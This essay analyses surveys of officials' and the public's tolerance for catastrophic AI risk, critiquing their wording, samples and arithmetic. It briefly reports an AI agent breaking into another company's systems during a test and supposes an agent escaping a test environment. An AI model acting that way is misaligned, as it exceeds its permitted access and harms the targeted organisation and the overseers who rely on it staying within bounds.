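All 111 people were based in the United States, and 87% work or have worked for the US government. Those with government experience have served a median of ten years and include former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council. Of this group, 47% have served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 17% in Congress or its support agencies.

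The published results do not separate current officials from former ones, so readers cannot use them to check davekasten's worry. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which advised on the survey, said many respondents were still serving. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes her as saying that this group had been very difficult to reach in the past.

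The sample also probably overrepresents people who regard AI as an important policy issue, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge, since 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. An admiral who has never thought about AI but would have to approve a system for the fleet might answer quite differently.

### Sorting the questions

Respondents were asked more than 70 questions, most of them about beliefs or policies. The table sorts those most directly related to catastrophic risk and military use.

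| Question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33% | Risk estimate |
| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents chose 10% or more | Risk estimate |
| Probability that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most chose less than 1% | Risk estimate |
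| Catastrophic risk that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% chose less than 1%, 26% chose 5% or more, 24% were too uncertain | Risk tolerance |
| Speed or safety in AI development | 38% balanced, 32% towards safety, 29% towards speed | Policy preference |
| Whether humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% agreed | Policy preference |
| Whether the US should seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons | 61% agreed | Policy preference |
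| Whether AI in nuclear command systems brings more risk than benefit | 50% more risk, 21% positive, 29% neutral or mixed | Estimate and tolerance combined |

Only the 42 people who took an optional section on nuclear weapons answered the last question. Their answers depend on both how many errors they expect and how many they would accept. Someone may see more risk than benefit because they expect many errors or because they are unwilling to accept even a few.

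Respondents disagreed most on the question about losing control. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, and 87% of respondents chose at least 10%. While 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, another 39% were sceptical. None of the 42 respondents who took the cybersecurity section was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope, and 48% of them thought it would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed the system.

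Some of the disagreement about control may come from the wording. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who did not print the full questionnaire, describe this item as being about AI that "operates outside human control". The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) adds "with no way to regain it". An AI agent that broke out of a test environment for a weekend would meet the first description but not the second. Respondents evidently didn't equate losing control with mass death, since only 40% put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or more. A tolerance question that mentioned only "loss of control" would therefore leave officials to imagine different harms.

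The press release also wrongly states that 33% of respondents expected to lose control within ten years. The 33% is the median respondent's estimate of the probability of losing control in that period. DiMolfetta's (2026) news article, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, puts a probability estimate in its headline, and a hurried reader could easily mistake the 10% for a level of risk that officials would accept.

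### The question about acceptable risk

One question asked respondents for the highest probability of catastrophe they thought society should tolerate in exchange for AI leadership and its economic and strategic gains. The 26% who would accept a risk of 5% or more include 12% who would accept 20% or more. By subtraction, about 15% must have chosen a limit between 1% and 5%. The median limit among those who gave one is therefore also in that range, probably towards the bottom.

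These are very high limits. If "catastrophe" meant at least 10 million deaths here too, a 20% risk amounts to at least 2 million expected deaths. The break-even formula implies that a respondent who would accept this risk regards the catastrophe as at most four times as bad as AI leadership is good.

The question was vague, so the result may not mean that an eighth of the security establishment would risk millions of lives. "AI leadership" could mean a lead of six months or ten years, and respondents had to guess what would happen if the United States gave up its lead. An official who expects China to take the lead and run the same risks might accept a 20% risk even if they are quite cautious, for the reasons given in the discussion of rivals.

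The low end is just as hard to interpret because the published result puts everyone below 1% in one group, which could include people who would accept a risk of 0.9%, one in a billion or zero. More than a third of respondents are in that group, and the differences among them matter most for a government choosing a limit.

The 24% who were too uncertain to answer may have no settled limit, or they may object to stating one as a number. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the disagreement as a sign that the more urgent question may be which actions to forbid "regardless of the odds". That doesn't follow, because three-quarters of respondents gave a limit even though the question was vague, and a more precise question might have persuaded some of the others to give one.

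### How many respondents think the risk is already too high

The institute's most publicised result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit. The percentage covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, so it represents 34 of all 111 respondents. Among those 56 people, 25 put their estimate in a higher range than their limit, 9 chose the same range for both, and 22 put their estimate in a lower range.

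Nine respondents chose the same range for their risk estimate and the risk they would accept, so their answers don't show which is higher. Someone who estimates the risk at 1.5% and would accept 4%, for example, may have chosen the same range for both. Only 25 of the 56 respondents, or 45%, clearly think the risk exceeds what society should accept. These figures don't establish the claim, made in one of the published report's chart headings, that "most experts" place the risk above their threshold.

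A deeper problem is that the two questions concern different risks. The estimate covers a catastrophe caused by anyone's AI before 2050, including Chinese systems and terrorists' misuse of free ones. The tolerance is the risk society should accept in return for leadership, which a respondent could reasonably read as the risk that leadership adds. Suppose an official estimates the total risk at 10% and believes that 8 points of it would remain if the United States gave up its lead. If she would accept up to 5 added points, the 2 points added by American leadership are within her limit. But because her 10% estimate exceeds her 5% tolerance, she is counted as finding the risk too high.

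Still, asking the same people for both numbers was a good idea. A second round could fix the comparison by asking for two estimates, one if the United States keeps its lead and one if it doesn't, and comparing the difference between them with the limit.

A second round would also provide a natural experiment, because the first closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, is sure that such incidents would have influenced the results. Such incidents should raise respondents' estimates of the risk, but give them much less reason to change how much risk they would accept, since the incidents don't alter how bad 10 million deaths would be or how valuable a lead is. If both numbers changed, respondents might not be distinguishing between the two questions.

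### Military uses and red lines

When respondents ranked the dangers of AI in the armed forces, 62% included in their top three the danger that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can control. Respondents saw the greatest opportunities in cyber defence (73%) and in intelligence analysis and threat prediction (61%). Only 2% saw no significant opportunity.

Respondents also chose "red lines", or uses of AI they would rule out. Almost all (96%) would leave decisions to use nuclear weapons to humans, and 89% would bar AI from autonomously controlling the systems that command nuclear forces. Support was lower for bans on autonomous military action that could escalate a conflict between states (70%), autonomous cyber operations (67%) and lethal force without human authorisation (56%), and lowest for a ban on mass surveillance (52%).

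Officials may support the same red line for different reasons, so supporting one does not necessarily mean having a risk tolerance of zero. One official may oppose AI control of nuclear weapons because she thinks the software would make too many mistakes, which is a risk estimate. Another may believe that a person must always be answerable for such a decision, however reliable the AI is. A researcher could distinguish these reasons by asking whether each official would keep the ban if tests had shown that the AI made a tenth as many errors as human officers. Neither official has said what probability of catastrophe she would accept for a military gain.

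### The funder's position

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. In October 2025, the month the Barometer began, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence unless there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. Its head of AI and national security, Hamza Chaudhry, said in the press release that the survey should be a "wake up call for policymakers". At the launch event, Mauro reports, Chaudhry asked for better access to AI security tools for organisations such as water utilities, detailed talks with China, and more use of the US executive's existing powers.

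The think tank states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The results are also somewhat reassuring, because a funder that wanted only alarming numbers would be unlikely to welcome the finding that 26% of respondents would accept a risk of 5% or more. But some sceptics of AI risk may have ignored an invitation that mentioned this funder. Adding a second sponsor that favours faster development and publishing the full questionnaire would each make the next survey more credible.

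### A survey about how to set limits

Before the Barometer, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford had surveyed experts about limits on AI, but had not asked what those limits should be. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. About 28 participants, or 24.1% of those who gave their sector, worked in the public sector. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

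Four of the statements were about what to base a risk threshold on, meaning a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Expert opinion scored 0.63, thresholds from other industries 0.61, and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. These scores are practically identical, and all fall between neutral and "somewhat agree". Revealed preferences, meaning the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving, scored −0.02.

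The questionnaire defines "expert opinions" as surveys of how much risk a diverse set of experts considers acceptable. Participants therefore gave mild support to the kind of question the Barometer later asked security professionals. But Schuett and colleagues asked how limits should be set, not what they should be, so nobody can derive a risk tolerance from their results.

Some other answers would help in designing a tolerance survey. Participants disagreed with having a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and wanted different thresholds for different harms (1.22), which is a reason to ask officials about extinction and economic damage separately. They worried that reliable methods for estimating risk don't exist (1.23) and that companies might downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). Perhaps for these reasons, they were neutral on average (0.00) about a statement opposing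 strict rules forbidding deployment above a risk threshold.

Private-sector participants agreed less than others that limits on an AI system's capabilities should follow from limits on risk. Their average response was −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Schuett and colleagues don't report the public-sector answers separately, and to protect anonymity, they won't release the data needed to work them out.

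### Other recent surveys

Several surveys from 2026 cover related questions. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that 272 experts put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years at 10% or more. The participants included policymakers from national governments, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The figure is an estimate of the risk, not the level of risk the participants would accept.

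In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is an estimate of how likely governments are to act, not of how much risk would prompt them to. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That policy preference could reflect a high estimate of the risk, a low tolerance for it, or both.

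No published survey appears to have asked sitting legislators, their staff or regulators, as a separate group, for the highest probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept. The Barometer comes closest, but it included only about 16 people with experience in Congress and doesn't give their answers separately.

### Why officials are hard to survey

Low response rates leave these estimates very uncertain. If all 111 of the Barometer's respondents answered the tolerance question, about 39 set a limit below 1%. Among the 350 people invited, the true share could range from 11%, if none of the others would set such a limit, to 79%, if all of them would. Recruiting through personal networks adds bias, since people tend to recommend colleagues who share their interests. Researchers could instead list everyone who holds certain posts in a few departments and send them three questions that take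 five minutes to answer. They would learn less from each person, and getting the departments' permission might take months.

Former officials have more time and fewer rules to follow, but nobody will blame them for the next decision, and their knowledge of rivals' programmes goes out of date. Reporting current and former officials separately would help, but it requires a larger sample than the Barometer's. If the Barometer had surveyed 55 of each, a gap of less than about 18 percentage points in the share with limits below 1% could easily have been due to chance. Questioning the same people shortly before and after they leave office would be more informative, but it would take years and some would drop out.

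A serving official can answer in more than one capacity. She might personally accept no more than a 0.1% risk, recommend 0.5% in a memo because she knows what her minister wants, and expect her department to approve 1%. The Barometer asked instead what society should accept. Researchers can ask for her own limit, the limit she would recommend and the limit she expects her department to apply. Her department's expected limit is probably the best guide to what the government will do, while her own limit is a better guide to her values. But asking for all three triples the number of questions, and some officials would need clearance to discuss their department's position, in which case a press office is unlikely to approve an answer that contains a number.

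Officials also have good reason to fear a leak. "General would accept 5% chance of ten million deaths" would be a damaging headline, however sensible the general's reasoning. The Barometer promised strict confidentiality and published only combined results. Its 16 interviews helped more people finish the survey, but those respondents had to say their answers aloud to a researcher. The Barometer acknowledges that this may have pushed them toward more socially acceptable answers.

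With a technique called randomised response, even the researcher doesn't know what an individual believes. Each official privately rolls a die before answering whether she would accept a risk of 1% or more. If she rolls a one she says yes, if she rolls a six she says no, and otherwise she tells the truth. Anyone who sees a "yes" can't tell whether it came from the official or the die. If *π* is the share who would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is

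1/6 + (2/3)*π*.

So if 40% say yes, the estimate of *π* is 35%. This method is less precise, so the researcher needs about 2.4 times as many respondents for the same margin of error, which would have meant roughly 260 people instead of 111. The researcher also can't compare an individual's estimate with her limit, a comparison the Barometer did make.

People may answer strategically even when their answers are confidential. An official who wants tighter regulation can name a very low limit, and one who wants to race China can name a very high one. Reporting the median reduces the effect of such answers. If 20 officials would accept a 0.1% risk and one says 20%, the average rises to about 1%, while the median stays at 0.1%. However, the median also hides sincere minority views, and it offers little protection if a whole department agrees on its answer beforehand. Researchers can also ask for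 limits on several harms and benefits, since an invented position is harder to keep consistent across many questions, but busy officials may not finish a longer survey.

Classified knowledge is the hardest problem for researchers outside government to solve. An official may set a high limit on acceptable risk because she has read secret reports that a rival is about to deploy a similar system, and she can't explain this to a researcher. Researchers can ask her to assume the rival will act in a particular way, but this helps only if she can set aside what she has read. Alternatively, researchers with security clearances could question officials in a secure building and publish only the totals. Outsiders would have to trust results they couldn't check, and the government could block publication if it disliked the results.

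## Surveys of the public about AI trade-offs

Members of the public are much easier to survey than officials. They don't need a department's permission to answer, few have confidential information, and a polling firm can question 2,000 of them in three days. But most polls about AI ask only how worried people are or how dangerous they think it is. A survey from Australia also asked whether people would accept a stated probability of catastrophe in exchange for a stated benefit.

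### What 933 Australians would accept

Researchers at the University of Queensland questioned 933 Australians for the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. They compiled their technical report in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), so the answers predate the AI incidents and warnings of 2026. The psychologist Michael Noetel summarises the main results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

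| Question, in paraphrase | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| How safe AI systems should be compared with commercial aviation | 94% wanted them at least as safe | Risk tolerance, with no stated benefit |
| Whether to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would refuse | Risk tolerance |
| Whether to delay advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support the delay | Willingness to pay, in time |
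| Whether government should put managing risks or driving innovation first | 72% chose managing risks | Policy preference |

Noetel writes that 94% "expect" AI to match aviation's level of safety. Noetel clearly means that they demand this level, not that they predict it, which would be a risk estimate, because the article contrasts the 94% with experts' much gloomier forecasts.

The ten-year delay would reduce the risk by 4.5 percentage points, so people who supported it valued each point at 2.2 or more years of advanced AI. A majority would support even a 50-year delay, although many of them would die before the technology arrived. If that delay reduced the risk by the same amount, they valued each point at 11 years or more. Their support shows that they would wait a long time to reduce the risk, but not how much risk they would accept. Someone whose limit is 0.01% should prefer a 0.5%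 risk to a 5% risk and still regard both as intolerable.

### Safer than flying, or a 1% chance of catastrophe

Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, so a 1% risk of catastrophe is 300,000 times as high. Yet many respondents must have both accepted the 1% risk and asked for AI to be at least as safe as aviation, since 94% asked for that level of safety. If everyone who did not refuse the 1% risk accepted it, at least 44% of respondents, or about 410 people, gave both answers. This minimum would be lower if some people were undecided, for example 34% if 10% were.

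However, the ratio of 300,000 compares one passenger's risk on one journey with a 1% chance of an event that could kill a large part of humanity. Noetel also gives aviation's death toll as about 150 a year, which at 1 in 30 million implies about 4.5 billion passenger journeys, so the aviation figure is a risk per passenger journey. The table converts "as safe as flying" into a limit on the risk of catastrophe in three ways. All three assume that the catastrophe would kill a tenth of 8 billion people and that the risk lasts for the 75 years to 2100.

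| Meaning of "as safe as flying" | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe | How many times higher 1% is |
|---|---|---|
| The same probability as dying on one flight | 1 in 30 million | 300,000 |
| As many expected deaths as aviation would cause by 2100 | About 1 in 71,000 | About 700 |
| As much personal danger as taking two flights a year until 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 200 |

So the gap is large in any unit, but the choice of unit changes it by a factor of 1,500.

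The respondents may still have been consistent, because the 1% risk came with an enormous benefit and the aviation comparison apparently came with none. For small risks, the break-even probability is roughly proportional to the benefit. Someone who would accept at most a 1% risk for 20 more years of life should accept at most a risk 200 times smaller for a benefit worth about five weeks of life. If respondents expect roughly that much benefit from ordinary AI products, their two answers are consistent. With the ratio of 300,000, the benefit would have to be worth only 35 minutes of life, which seems low for a technology but might be about right for a single use.

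Respondents may also have had different technologies in mind. "AI systems" could suggest a chatbot or a self-driving car, which people can reasonably want to be as safe as a plane, while a machine that solves climate change sounds like a different kind of technology. Some people probably didn't weigh the numbers. Few passengers know that the risk of a flight is 1 in 30 million, so "as safe as a plane" may only have meant "very safe", and 1% may have sounded small. Researchers could test this by showing respondents both of their answers and the ratio between them, then asking which answer they want to keep.

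The half who refused the 1% risk are also puzzling if people care only about their own lifespans. Someone with 40 years left, who would gain 20 more if all went well but die at once in a catastrophe, would break even at a 33% risk (20/(20 + 40)). Many must therefore have had other reasons for refusing. They may have cared about other people and future generations, doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, or thought nobody has the right to take such a gamble for everyone.

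Noetel concludes that even the lowest expert estimate of catastrophic risk, 2%, is far above what the public will tolerate. The survey supports this for the half of respondents who refused a 1% risk, but the published result does not rule out that the others would have accepted 2%, 5% or more for the same benefits.

### How AI became 4,000 times riskier than aviation

According to Noetel, AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as aviation by expert assessments and 30,000 times by AI experts' own estimates. These ratios seem to compare expected deaths per year. Multiplying aviation's 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day, which fits Noetel's image of five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day. The ratios can't come from dividing AI's probability by aviation's, since 2% is 600,000 times 1 in 30 million.

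We can reconstruct how a 2% forecast could become 600,000 deaths a year. Noetel cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. These match the median answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise in which superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 2.13% and AI experts gave 12%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction were 0.38% and 3%, respectively.

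Suppose that extinction kills 8 billion people and any lesser catastrophe kills 800 million. The superforecasters' answers then imply

0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 800 million = 44.4 million

expected deaths, where 1.75% is the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction. Spread over 75 years, this is about 592,000 a year, or 3,900 times aviation's toll. The same calculation for the AI experts gives 28,000. Both results are close enough to the published ratios that Noetel and colleagues probably did something very similar.

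The arithmetic behind the claim is therefore sound, but the forecasts are very uncertain. About two-thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction. If that probability were ten times too high, the ratio would fall to about 1,800. Nobody can check the 592,000 expected deaths against an actual count, as investigators can with deaths in plane crashes. Averaging over 75 years also makes the danger look constant, when most of it could lie decades ahead or within the next few years, so Noetel's description of it as the risk Australians "currently face" is misleading.

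### Why concern doesn't reveal a tolerance

American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A government can't infer from the 73% figure how much risk those people would accept. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might worry about it every day and still want AI development to continue for the sake of cures for common diseases.

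People who see no danger from AI may still be unwilling to accept one. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% of Australians said that AI presented a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years, and 75% said it did not. If the people in Noetel's survey held similar views, at least a quarter of them saw no such risk but would still refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe.

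Asking people to rate several goals doesn't show how they would trade them off either. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. At least about a quarter must have rated both goals that highly, but the poll didn't ask which they would sacrifice. The finding that 64% said AI was developing "too fast" also doesn't show what they would give up to slow it down.

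### Slowing down and falling behind

A Politico poll came closer to measuring a real trade-off. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Of those surveyed, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Nearly half (48%) said that AI was already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the potential benefits.

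At least 15% of respondents therefore saw a moderate or greater risk of AI destroying humanity but did not choose a pause. They may tolerate a high risk, but they may also have used "moderate" to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance, or thought that a pause would fail. Those who chose a pause showed only that they expected more risk than they would accept, not how much they expected or would accept.

The party split could also reflect different estimates of the risk, different willingness to accept it, or both. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, while Donald Trump's voters were nearly evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. But 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters, so their estimates differed too. Pollsters could separate the two explanations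 by comparing Harris and Trump voters who gave the same answer about the size of the risk. If their support for a pause still differed, beliefs about the size of the risk could not fully explain the gap.

Politico also asked about losing ground to other countries. It found that Americans were divided on whether it was acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind in order to mitigate that risk" (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping a lead.

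Other polls found much larger majorities for safety. In a Fox News survey reported by Balara (2025), 8 in 10 registered voters favored careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 found majority support for stricter regulation even when the question mentioned that the United States might lose its lead, as Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

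The wording probably explains part of the difference. A voter can choose "careful" development in the Fox poll and still hope that the country stays ahead, whereas Politico's question stated the possible loss explicitly. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, found in 2024 that the prospect of China leading in AI could weaken support for limits on the technology, though only a minority still preferred rapid development. The polls also differed in timing and respondents, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

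"Falling behind" also assumes that the United States is ahead, which many Americans doubt. In a June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 31% of men thought China was more advanced in AI and 18% thought the United States was. Among women, the figures were 41% and 7%. Someone who thinks China already leads may take the question to be about falling further behind, or may see little left to protect. A clearer question would state the current lead and how many months of that lead the country would lose.

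It would also state whether China would slow down too. A joint slowdown would reduce the American lead much less than a unilateral one, but voters disagree about working with other countries on AI. In a Fox News poll in May 2026, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with others on regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Two people with the same risk tolerance could answer Politico's question differently because only one of them thinks a joint slowdown is possible.

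### Whether public answers can stand in for officials' answers

If the public and officials had similar limits, researchers could survey the public instead of recruiting officials. The closest comparison is between the Australian survey and the AI Risk Barometer, a survey of American security practitioners. Among practitioners who were certain enough to answer, about 46% set a limit below 1%, while half of the Australians refused a 1% risk. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the practitioners were considering the gains from AI leadership, while the Australians were offered an end to climate change and 20 more years of life. If the Australians had been asked about AI leadership instead, many more might have refused.

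Better evidence comes from experiments in which political elites and the public answer the same questions. Joshua Kertzer's meta-analysis of 162 pairs of experimental effects, each measured once in a political elite and once in the public, found that the two groups mostly responded alike. He also found, using 12 waves of foreign-policy surveys spanning 43 years, that much of the gap in their attitudes reflects elites' age, sex and education.

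Researchers can test a questionnaire on the public first, without needing any of the few officials willing to take part. If describing a risk by decade instead of by year makes the public more cautious, it will probably do the same to officials.

But an experimental effect is a difference between answers, so two groups can show the same effect while starting from very different levels. Suppose a change in wording halves the public's average limit from 2% to 1% and officials' average from 0.1% to 0.05%. The proportional effect is the same, but the public would accept 20 times as much risk under either wording. Kertzer's 162 pairs can't show whether the two groups would accept similar levels of risk of a global catastrophe, particularly because experiments on politicians and diplomats have mostly dealt with far more familiar decisions.

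Researchers could adjust a public sample to resemble officials in age, sex and education, but officials often differ from the public in other ways too. Balara reports that men, voters aged 65 and over, and conservatives were more supportive of rapid AI development than women, younger voters and liberals. All else being equal, an official class that is older and more male than the country should therefore lean towards faster development. In the casualty survey described earlier, however, military officers distinguished between missions much more sharply than the public did, and adjusting for age and sex is unlikely to remove that difference.

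It would be better to ask both groups the same tolerance questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute already does this for risk estimates, asking AI experts, superforecasters and the public how likely an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is. If it also asked for the highest chance they would accept in exchange for a fixed benefit, researchers could measure the gap in tolerance directly.

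### Whose tolerance should count

The public's limits may be a better guide than officials' to what a government should do, even if officials' limits better predict what it will do. The public would suffer most of the deaths in a catastrophe, and officials and companies have interests of their own, such as winning elections or beating competitors. Only 23% of the Australians whom Noetel and colleagues surveyed trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

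*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, argues that the acceptable failure rate should be set through structured public deliberation, not by engineers or self-certifying companies. It cites aviation's one-in-a-billion standard as a precedent, but also says that standard came from expert consensus. The example therefore supports leaving the number to specialists at least as well as it supports public deliberation.

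Most people know little about AI, which is the usual objection to relying on the public. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) surveyed 2,010 Australians in January and found that only 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan. This is a strong reason not to use the public's estimates of AI risk, but a weaker reason not to use their risk tolerances, because people can judge how bad 10 million deaths would be without knowing about AI policy. However, they would need some idea of what a country could do with a year's lead in AI to say how much risk it is worth.

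Unstable answers are a more serious problem. The Safe AI Campaign found that 46% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. About two months later, a poll by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, put the figure at 64%, and its next poll put it at 65%, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). Opinion is unlikely to have shifted 18 points in two months and then held steady, so differences in the questions or answer options probably explain most of the gap. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities warned that polls on such unfamiliar topics might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", which people give because they were asked.

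Some answers are more reliable than this suggests. Rethink Priorities cites a YouGov poll in which support for pausing some AI development was between 58% and 61%, depending on the wording, and opposition was between 19% and 23%. Few people in the American polls want faster development for its own sake. The general direction of public opinion therefore seems fairly reliable, but a government that needs a limit has to choose a number, and the Australian answers about acceptable risk are far apart. An official who wanted to block a system could cite the 94% who demanded aviation's level of safety, while the developer could cite the same survey to argue that about half the country might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe if the benefits were large enough.

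*Bounding the Black Box* argues that where society has no agreed failure rate, deliberation has to create the agreement, not just record existing norms. That seems right for catastrophic AI risk, and it favours a citizens' panel over an opinion poll. A few hundred randomly chosen people could hear from experts who disagree, state the highest risk they would accept for each of several benefits, see where their answers conflict, and revise them. Panels in other countries would be needed too, because 933 Australians can't consent to a global risk for everyone else. If the panels' limits still ranged from 1 in 30 million to 1% for the same harm and benefit, governments would know that the public had no single tolerance to adopt.

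## Acceptable risk inferred from behaviour and economic models

One survey can support limits as far apart as 1 in 30 million and 1%, so a separate check is useful. Engineers and economists have tried to infer risk tolerance without asking people directly, either from the risks people already run or from how much they value income and years of life.

### Risks that society already lives with

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate acceptable risk. He assumed that society had reached an "essentially optimum" balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so he could infer what risks people accept from the death rates of familiar activities. For example, he counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used that rate as a benchmark for nuclear power.

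Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in money. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit made about eight times the risk acceptable. By the break-even formula, when the acceptable risk is small, doubling the benefit should only about double it.

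Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption in 1978 by asking people directly. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and said how much safer each should be or how much riskier it could acceptably be. They generally thought existing risks were too high, and saw little relationship between an activity's risks and its benefits. But they accepted higher risks from activities they considered more beneficial. The results partly supported Starr's view that people will accept more risk in return for more benefit, but contradicted his assumption that existing risks already reflect that trade-off.

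The sample was small and unusual, though a more diverse group of Americans ranked the risks in almost the same order nearly 40 years later. Starr's rule about involuntary risks has held up less well. Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein later questioned it, according to the summary *Facts and Fears* (2009). Involuntary hazards also tend to be dreaded and uncontrollable, so it is hard to tell which feature people object to.

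Starr's method would work especially badly for AI. Someone who stops using a chatbot is still exposed to the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the fact that more than a billion people use AI systems doesn't show that they accept that risk. This may be why the experts surveyed about AI thresholds were neutral about using revealed preferences.

### The value of a statistical life

Individual choices are better evidence when the person who takes a risk can also avoid it. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that economists calculate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, and from how much more they earn in dangerous jobs. This value is the total a large group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death.

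Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation used this value for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

For small risks, dividing a benefit by this value gives the highest risk worth taking for it. If an AI system would bring each person $1,000, the limit is $1,000/$11,800,000, or about 1 in 12,000.

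Researchers can use the same value to check a stated tolerance for risk. Some respondents to the AI Risk Barometer would accept a 20% risk of catastrophe in exchange for AI leadership, or about 2 million expected deaths if a catastrophe kills 10 million people. At $11.8 million each, preventing those deaths would be worth $23.6 trillion, more than four-fifths of what the United States produces in a year. A respondent might still accept the 20% risk for a lead of several decades, but should probably reconsider if they expect the lead to last only six months.

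This method doesn't work when the risk is extinction. Valuing 8 billion lives at $11.8 million each gives $94 quadrillion, a sum nobody could pay because it is roughly 800 times the world's yearly output. Few people would accept certain death for $11.8 million either, since they wouldn't be alive to spend it. The price of each extra unit of risk must therefore rise as the risk grows, and how fast it rises can't be estimated from data on helmets and wages. A worker who takes a dangerous job also expects family, friends and country to survive an accident, whereas extinction would destroy all of these and prevent later generations from existing.

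### Growth weighed against extinction

The economist Charles Jones deals with part of this problem by using a utility function, which gives the value of a year of life at any level of consumption. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a government chooses whether to adopt an AI that would speed up economic growth but might kill everyone immediately. If *U*₀ is the total value of people's lives without the AI and *U*₁ is their value if the AI works, the highest acceptable risk is

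*δ\** = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁.

This is the break-even probability again, with *U*₀ as the loss and *U*₁ − *U*₀ as the benefit.

The utility of a year with consumption *c* is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

or *ū* + ln *c* when *γ* is 1. The curvature *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and death counts as zero. Jones chooses the constant *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. This matches American figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for consumption.

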